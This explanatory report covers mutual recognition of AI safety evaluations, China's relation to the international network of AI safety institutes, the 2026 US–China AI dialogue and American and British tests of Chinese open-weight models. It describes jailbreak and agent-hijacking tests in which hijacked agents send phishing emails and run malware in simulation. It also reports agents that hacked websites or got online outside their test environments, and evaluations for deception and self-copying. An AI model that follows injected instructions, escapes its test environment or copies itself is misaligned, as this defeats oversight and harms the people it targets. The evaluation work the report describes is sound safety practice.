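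CCRA members agreed on a new direction in Paris in September 2012. The CCRA Management Committee's *Vision Statement* called for more standardisation to get "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results". Members would base recognition on a level they could all achieve. This required shared "protection profiles", which list the security requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* describes governments, developers and laboratories writing these profiles together.

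The revised arrangement took effect in September 2014. Members now recognise certificates based on a collaborative profile, and other certificates only up to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security agency. A laboratory can still evaluate a product at EAL 4 or higher, but the arrangement does not require other members to recognise the additional assurance.

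Shared profiles can take years to write. A group working on dedicated security components, hardware that protects things such as encryption keys, released a draft in December 2016 and published its first finished profile in September 2020 (Common Criteria, *News and Events*, 2025). An AI test that took almost four years to agree on would probably be designed for models that are no longer in use.

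Since June 2019, members have also archived certificates after five years unless someone extends them. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, since Anthropic went from its first Mythos model to Mythos 5.1 in about half a year. Even if a developer changes nothing, an accurate result can go out of date because people may find better ways to attack the model or draw out its abilities.

The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cyber security agency said that British companies showed little demand for certification and that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security, which also depends on design, awareness of threats and quick responses. The UK still recognises certificates from other members. New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021, while Poland and Qatar started in 2023.

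Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* now lists 18 countries that issue certificates and 18 that only recognise them. The issuers include seven of the Network's ten members: the United States, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Kenya is not on the list, and the EU does not participate as a body. The Network could offer its members a similar choice between issuing results and only accepting them. Members without access to unreleased models could accept results from the British or American institute, and begin issuing their own once they had the staff and access.

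Common Criteria members began with a shared vocabulary and methods, and moved directly to recognising each other's results. When they found that the results were not comparable enough, they moved towards a single standard for each type of product and limited their recognition of results from other evaluations.

### How China works outside the Common Criteria

China is not a member of the recognition arrangement, but Chinese companies can still obtain certificates that its members recognise. In 2020, for example, the testing company DEKRA evaluated Huawei's software for 5G base stations at Huawei's expense, and Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN) certified the software at EAL 4 with an addition for fixing flaws. Because the evaluation used no shared profile, the other members had to recognise the result only up to EAL 2, plus the part on fixing flaws.

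Some of the preparation can take place in China. Applus+ Laboratories' *Shanghai IT laboratory receives ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation* describes staff in Shanghai helping clients before the official evaluation, while certification takes place in Spain. ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for testing laboratories. The company has an interest in advertising the service, but the arrangement makes sense because a recognised certificate must come from a member's certification body, while the developer can come from anywhere.

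China uses much the same technical language as the Common Criteria. Code of China's *GB/T 18336.2-2024 Cybersecurity technology* (2024) describes a Chinese standard whose catalogue of security functions for evaluating IT products corresponds to part of the Common Criteria. Chinese and German engineers can therefore describe a firewall's features in similar terms, even though neither government has promised to accept the other's certificates.

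Foreign companies face additional requirements in China. Milton wrote in the China Business Review that information security products used by state agencies needed a separate Chinese certification, which covered eight categories of equipment. According to SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, some encryption products also need certification, including those bought by government agencies or used in critical infrastructure. CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China* warns that reviews may require companies to reveal source code, and that some companies have to redesign their products for the Chinese market.

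These costs fall mainly on companies that want to sell in China. Chinese companies can use the recognised system abroad while China keeps its own checks at home, but China cannot issue recognised certificates and has no seat on the committees that run the arrangement. A network of AI institutes that recognised each other's results could face a similar imbalance. A Chinese developer could ask a member institute to test its model, but a foreign developer could not expect Chinese regulators to accept the members' results.

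A government may also distrust the supplier of a certified product. A laboratory can examine one version of Huawei's software, but it cannot predict what Huawei will put in the next update or how the company would respond to pressure from its government. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, counted the militarisation of cyberspace among the obstacles to making the Common Criteria a global standard. Recognising each other's certificates can save rivals from repeating some tests, but they will probably still want to run their own on the products they fear most.

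### Which conditions AI evaluations already meet

| Condition | Measurement | Chemical safety | IT security | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable quantity | Units with agreed definitions | Defined effects of a substance | Security requirements, clearest where a shared profile exists | Scores on particular tasks, which depend on elicitation |
| A reference object | Objects that several institutes measure | Known substances in some tests | None for most products | Open-weight models could serve |
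| A check on the tester | Comparisons, quality systems and peer review | National monitoring, which the OECD evaluates | National certification bodies | No common system |
| The same product after the test | Until the instrument drifts | Yes, if the composition is the same | Only the certified version | Only if the model, safeguards and tools stay the same |
| Level needed for recognition | Comparable results | Detailed shared methods | A near-single standard for each product type | Depends on the test |

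AI institutes are closest to meeting these conditions for simple, automated tests on open-weight models. They could begin by recognising each other's results on these tests. A mistake would do little harm, because any member could repeat the test.

Tests of unreleased models are much harder to recognise, although recognising them would save the most work. A partner usually cannot repeat the test, and the developer may change the model before its release. The institute's report would therefore have to identify the exact version, the safeguards, the tools and the computing budget, much as a Common Criteria certificate names one version of a product. Members could agree that recognition ends when the developer changes any of these in a way that might affect the result, or when someone finds a much better way to elicit the model's capabilities.

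Members would also need some way to catch a careless or lenient institute. Repeating every test would defeat the purpose, but they could repeat a random sample. Suppose an institute issues 20 faulty results in a year, and its partners repeat each result with a probability of 10 percent. The chance that they repeat at least one of the faulty ones is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. They would still have to notice the fault, and they would need access to the models. Developers could make that easier by agreeing in advance to a second test if the sample happens to include their model.

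Recognition also depends on someone being required to obtain test results. Chemical companies value Mutual Acceptance of Data because governments require safety studies, and interest in the Common Criteria faded in Britain when few customers asked for certificates. For AI models, the requirement would come mainly from the EU, which already has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has had to publish procedures for running that scheme alongside the international arrangement. If the AI Office began accepting foreign evaluations, it would face a similar task, and the other institutes would have to find out which of their results met the requirements of European law.

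## Why is China outside the network, and what links it to the members?

China took part in the 2023 and 2024 summits that led to the Network but has never been a member. Nobody involved has published a full account of the reasons. Western writers point to distrust of China and to the fact that it had no institute that could join until 2025. Chinese officials say that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, and object to closed groups of countries. China now has a body that presents itself as its equivalent of a safety institute, and in September 2026 it agreed to an official AI dialogue with the United States. The two governments have not announced any shared testing so far.

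### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

A Chinese vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, although some people fiercely opposed China's participation. China signed the summit's declaration, whose signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

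At the Seoul summit six months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments. The Chinese government did not sign the statement that led to the Network. Leaders adopted that statement in an online session that China did not attend, though it sent a representative to the ministers' meeting the next day. When the members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China had no formal role.

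According to DigiChina, observers could only guess why China was outside the network. China may have been slow to set up an institute because its bureaucracy had no precedent for one. The organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

The lack of an institute can't be the whole explanation, since Australia was a founding member long before it opened its centre.

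The membership better fits the idea of a like-minded group. The governments that signed in Seoul were the United States and its allies and close partners. American policy has since made a Chinese application seem less likely. In February 2026, NIST gave countering authoritarian influence as one of its reasons for taking part in the Network, and a member with that aim is unlikely to propose admitting China. If the members decide on admission by consensus, a single objection would be enough to keep China out.

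Chinese officials may have held off on creating an institute because they expected no invitation to the network and feared embarrassment. The organisers could then have pointed out that China had no institute to invite. Without documents from either side, this is a guess.

### What Chinese officials say

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative days before the Bletchley summit, and its position has changed little since. On 28 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for a fair system of AI governance (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). A month later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development,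 governance*, 2026).

Chinese officials also criticise smaller groups directly. On 16 November a reporter asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Her answer was about such groups in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how Beijing sees the Network.

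This position is partly a matter of principle, since every country has a seat at the United Nations, while the Network has one African member and none from Latin America. It is also practical, because China has far more supporters in the General Assembly than it would have among the Network's ten members, most of which are American allies.

But China does not always insist on working through the United Nations. It attended the Bletchley Park summit and accepted a bilateral dialogue with Washington. When a reporter asked whether that dialogue marked a change of policy, Guo presented it as something China could do alongside its work at the UN. China may therefore object less to small groups as such than to groups whose members and rules other governments have already chosen.

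The United States has the opposite objection. At the November 2026 Shenzhen summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, President Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Because Beijing finds the Network hard to accept in its present form, and Washington would have the same difficulty with a UN body that set test standards, the remaining option is bilateral talks, which exclude the other nine members of the Network.

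### A counterpart that does not test

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared shortly before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The summit's official list of side events described it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its Chinese name is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", and the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Chinese and British officials could therefore both promise to work on *anquan* while the Chinese official has forbidden political content in mind and the British official has biological weapons in mind.

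CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua University, Peking University |
| Research institutes and laboratories | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Research bodies under the industry ministry | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) |

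The list leaves out two bodies whose names more obviously suggest an AI safety institute: the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance and a similar group in Shanghai. Both opened in 2024.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and concludes that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. The association also advises the government but, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test models itself. Forming a coalition let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions and placed no new demands on Chinese developers. This structure alone does not set China apart, since Canada, France and India also built their institutes partly from existing bodies.

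Its influence comes from its people, who include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour); and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. When it launched, it had named ten experts but no director, and DigiChina could not tell whether it would have a secretariat.

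CnAISDA's leaders say the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but say the exact relationship is unclear, and they suspect the government was motivated more by wanting a place in international discussions than by worry about catastrophic risks. They are most puzzled by CCID's membership, because CCID had done little work on AI. It may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

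This makes CnAISDA a good first contact for a foreign institute but poorly suited to running tests, although several of its members could run them. In metrology, many institutes take part in the recognition arrangement through a signatory. CnAISDA could similarly sign an agreement while Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT did the testing. The partners would need to know which body was responsible for the results and whether it could share them without a ministry's permission.

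### What Chinese tests look for

Unlike most of the Network's members, China requires tests by law. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials also test the models by asking them questions.

The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, described what the assessment involves in a technical document issued in February 2024. A later version became a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Reviewers draw at least 1,000 at random, and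 at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

The company also tests refusals by drawing a sample of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first sample and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

The sample is large enough to give a fairly precise average. At a pass rate of 90 percent, the standard error is

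√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.009

or about 1 point. But an average over so many risks can hide a serious failure. If the 1,000 questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32. A model that failed every question on one of them would lose 3.2 points and could still pass.

China's filing test also measures a service's responses, not how much a determined attacker could extract from the model behind it. A chatbot like the one that gave UK AISI an anthrax recipe could do well on the test by refusing the first few requests.

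Chinese researchers do test for more dangerous abilities. According to Singer and colleagues, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy have run evaluations for risks ranging from output that might damage China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published results for recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, and self-copying. No model crossed the "red line" for intolerable risk in any area. Most crossed the "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

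| Risk | China's filing test | Chinese research bodies | The Network's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden political content | A central concern | Included in some tests | Not a subject of the joint exercises |
| Privacy and intellectual property | Included | Included in some tests | Included in the February 2025 exercise |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No test of the model's full ability | Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Mainly the British and American institutes |
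| Hacking | No test of the model's full ability | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Two joint exercises and individual institutes |
| Deception and self-copying | Not included | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Some institutes |

China and the network's members have the most to compare in areas where Chinese law requires the least of developers. China's regulator can keep a service off the market, but its compulsory test mainly covers content. Shanghai AI Laboratory studies many of the same questions as the British institute, but it cannot force a developer to hand over an unreleased model or delay a launch.

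This may be changing. TC260's AI safety framework, issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, lists the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control among the risks, but it is guidance and prescribes no tests for them. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). AFP also reported that some Chinese companies were limiting their models' hacking abilities, and that Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety start-up, had published an evaluation report in October.

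Foreign governments may still learn little from this work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", because they already struggle to win trust abroad. Publishing bad results hurts any developer, but a Chinese one might also give foreign governments a reason to ban its products. However, outsiders can test many Chinese models without permission because the models are open-weight.

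### Scientists and Singapore

Chinese and Western scientists have met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. The participants spoke for themselves and could not bind their governments. A red line is also useful only if somebody can tell when a system has crossed it, so an agreement like this needs a way to test systems.

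Singapore connects the two groups more directly because it belongs to the Network and is on good terms with both China and the United States. In April 2025 it hosted about a hundred researchers from several countries, including those two, who agreed on a list of priorities for safety research called the Singapore Consensus. Risk assessment is one of the list's three main parts. Singapore also ran the Network's language tests, which included Mandarin. It is probably the member best placed to try working with a Chinese laboratory, although it would have to be careful with anything the Americans or the British had told it in confidence.

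### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The current dialogue began in September 2026. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover export controls on chips and that China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussions. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid, in-depth and constructive, and said they were part of the two countries' trade consultations.

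Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and jointly prevent misuse. Trump said they should keep talking and cooperate more.

Both governments then announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which China calls the AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. Their descriptions were similar, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, except that the White House used the term "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use it.

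Testing entered the official agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised his plan as sharing test methods and setting up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Bessent's statement was potentially the year's most important about China for the Network's members, but an American official was predicting what would happen at a meeting that had not yet taken place.

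Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. It also reports that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. It does not mention model testing, the incident channel or military AI.

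Trump told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimal limits on AI but had not discussed definitions (Zhang, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", without saying what these would be or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

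Both accounts include human control and the wish to keep talking. The only sources for the military understanding and the joint guardrails are American statements, and Bessent has so far said only that he expects an exchange on testing. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, so they may have left the details to their officials.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this competition and the military understanding. Exchanging test methods would be harder to reconcile with competition, because a good test of hacking ability also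 helps a developer measure its progress in making a model better at hacking.

### What an incident channel needs

The incident channel would need some common evaluation practice to be useful. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked in comments to AFP whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Without an agreed definition, one government might report something the other considered routine, or fail to report something the other considered an attack.

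A case from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a test from an organised operation. A team of investigators with roots in California said it had detected a "fleet" of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map application. According to AFP, Tencent replied that some agents had browsed the web in ways it had not intended, but that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. It said the activity came from its evaluations of other companies' models.

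An official channel could have carried Tencent's explanation within hours. But the American side would also have wanted evidence, such as the agents' instructions and logs, in a form its own specialists could read. The two countries would need shared terms for incidents and some agreement on what records testers keep. These are the easiest parts of interoperability, and the Network's members have already written down much of what the two countries would need.

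### Smaller steps than membership

Full membership for China looks unlikely while the United States treats the Network partly as a way to limit Chinese influence. China could take part in several other ways that would need less trust.

China could become an observer, attending some meetings without a vote. The Chinese experts in San Francisco came close to this role in 2024. An observer would hear why the members chose a method, which their published guidance often leaves out, and could point out where Chinese terms differ. Members would give up little by admitting an observer to sessions on topics such as statistics or reading logs.

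Members might say less with a Chinese official present, or move the useful discussions elsewhere. China might also refuse an invitation. Its government objects to exclusive groups and has little reason to accept a junior role in one, especially if it suspects that the members will later present their methods as a world standard. Inviting individual institutions, such as CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, would avoid some of these problems because neither side would have to settle China's status.

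A joint test on an open-weight model would produce more evidence. Suppose a Chinese laboratory and Singapore's institute both run the same 400 harmless tasks on the same published model, with the same settings. Singapore's model run succeeds on 30 tasks that the Chinese run fails, and the Chinese run succeeds on 10 that Singapore's fails. On the other 360 they agree. The two success rates differ by 20 tasks, or 5 points. Because the tasks are the same, the standard error of that difference is

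√(30 + 10 − 20²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. The gap is more than three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The teams would only have to read the transcripts of the 40 tasks on which they disagree to look for the cause.

Neither side would need a developer's permission or have to reveal secrets. Mandarin would be a sensible place to start, because graders in China might disagree with both the automated judge and the Australian graders from the February 2025 exercise. The teams should leave out political questions, because they would disagree on those for reasons unrelated to measurement.

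Such a test would show whether two laboratories can measure the same thing in the same way, but not whether China tests its unreleased models as carefully. A laboratory can follow an excellent method in a joint exercise without ever getting access to those models.

Bessent's proposal, as far as he described it, is for each country to explain how it tests a model before release but not what it found. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, suggests that the dialogue cover a related topic, what developers must do before they release a system. China already has pre-release rules on content, while pre-release tests in the United States are voluntary, so each side would have something to learn.

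Some methods are not safe to exchange, and Thurnherr would share detailed ones only case by case, even within the Network. General procedures carry less risk, and the most useful may be those for containing a test. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, Tencent's agents browsed the web unintentionally, and American security companies say that models from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI got online when they should not have. All three developers would benefit from better ways to keep an agent inside its test environment, and knowing these would do little to help anyone build a weapon.

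The weakness of this exchange is that a government could describe a thorough procedure that its developers do not follow, and the other side would have no results to check it against.

### Checking a claim without trusting the other side

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes to address this problem by turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, "We tested this version for 20 working days before release, with its safeguards switched off" is much closer to a checkable claim than "Our models are safe." The paper has Chinese and Western authors and comes from the Safe AI Forum, which also runs the scientists' dialogues.

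They group verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based types, which they regard as complementary. They also caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Options in the wider literature on verifying AI agreements include inspectors who visit a laboratory, mathematical techniques that prove a fact about a file without revealing its contents, and chips or data centres that keep hard-to-falsify records.

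A hash function can show whether a developer released the same model that it tested. It is a public formula that turns any file into a short code, and changing even one of the model's parameters gives a completely different code. The tester records the code during the test, and after the release, anyone with the model's file can recompute the code and compare it with the recorded one.

This works well for open-weight models. For a closed model, only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider have the file, so an outsider would need an inspector or trusted hardware to compute the code. The United States could therefore check many Chinese models from its own offices, but China could not do the same for the leading American models, which are closed. Beijing would be unlikely to see that as reciprocal, and American companies would resist letting Chinese inspectors near their models.

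The same tool could help with secret tests. Each side could publish the code of its private question set in advance. In a dispute, it could show the set to an agreed third party, who would compute the code and check whether anyone had changed the questions after seeing the results.

A tester's effort is much harder to verify. Logs can show the number of attempts and the computing power used, but a team can use a lot of computing power on poor prompts. If China reported that a model could not help with a biological weapon, a matching code would prove which model it had tested, and complete logs would show what it had done. The United States would still have to judge whether a better team would have gotten the model to help, which would require people who understand how the Chinese team works.

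## What can other countries learn about Chinese models without China's help?

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful open-weight models. Any institute can download these models and test them on its own computers without asking Beijing or the developer. The American and British institutes have done so several times since 2025 and now know a good deal about what China's published models can do. They know much less about how Chinese developers train and test their models, or about models no outsider has seen.

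### American tests, from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

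The differences in security were much larger. CAISI's testers tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When the testers used a common "jailbreak", a prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

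CAISI has since tested models from three Chinese developers.

| Model and developer | Release | CAISI's report | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require an agent |
| V4 Pro, DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About 8 months behind the leading American models |
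| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 | Similar to a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one on hacking |

To express a gap in months, CAISI uses a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with a single level of ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a single level of difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

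1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. On this scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and CAISI (2026) therefore put it eight months behind.

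A single overall level of ability doesn't show how much a model's performance differs between subjects. V4 Pro scored 96 percent on two sets of competition mathematics problems, about the same as GPT-5.5. On a test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and giving mathematics more weight would have narrowed the overall gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were only two months old.

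Z.ai also rated GLM-5.2 more favourably than CAISI did. The company claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored about 42 percent on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained on, while Opus 4.8 scored about 61 percent.

### The British study

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the institute's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which the institute chose as candidates for the most capable open-weight model when they were released.

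The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. In the institute's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

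A second test measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not a frontier model at the time. The headline gap of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. UK AISI considers this test weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because the institute has only a few such networks.

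The institute made little effort to adapt its methods to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against applying the result to anything except hacking.

CAISI and the British institute used different tasks and both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, which is much stronger evidence than either report alone. They differ more on V4 Pro, but CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag covers five subjects, while the British estimate of five months covers only one.

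A gap in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it was four months behind a model that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already far surpassed. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent.

### A test before the weights were out

Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, released their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

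Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged about 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did not carry out the most serious kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

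Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would usually be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

The institutes could run only a few of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot AI hosted it, and they based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone. Even these two institutes, which cooperate closely, have published numbers with small unexplained differences. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24 percent in the joint report two weeks later.

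### Objections to the American evaluations

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced the first DeepSeek report as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear "that American AI dominates". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the evaluators' disclaimers that the report did not assert any model's superiority and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

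Eric Hartford, who makes and gives away AI models without safeguards, called the report a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks nobody could check, left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and treated political bias as a security risk only when it was Chinese. He also accused CAISI of blurring the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to China, and a downloaded copy, which does not.

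CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open-weight model, gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong to say it didn't. But his objection has some merit, because CAISI's headline results compare DeepSeek with the best closed models. A later CAISI table allows a fairer comparison.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss (open) | DeepSeek V3.1 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
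| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the table's eight benchmarks and lost on the two that tested hacking. A reader comparing Chinese and American open models would have reached almost the opposite conclusion from Lutnick's.

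The security comparison has a similar problem. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the safeguards of closed American models with their developers' filters in place, and tested Chinese models without any added filters. This is realistic, because someone who downloads a model gets no filters with it. But it means that part of the difference comes from how developers distribute their models rather than how carefully they trained them.

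Private benchmarks are easier to defend because a developer can't train on the questions. But Hartford is right that outsiders can't check them. An institute from a third country could check them if CAISI let it run the tests in confidence.

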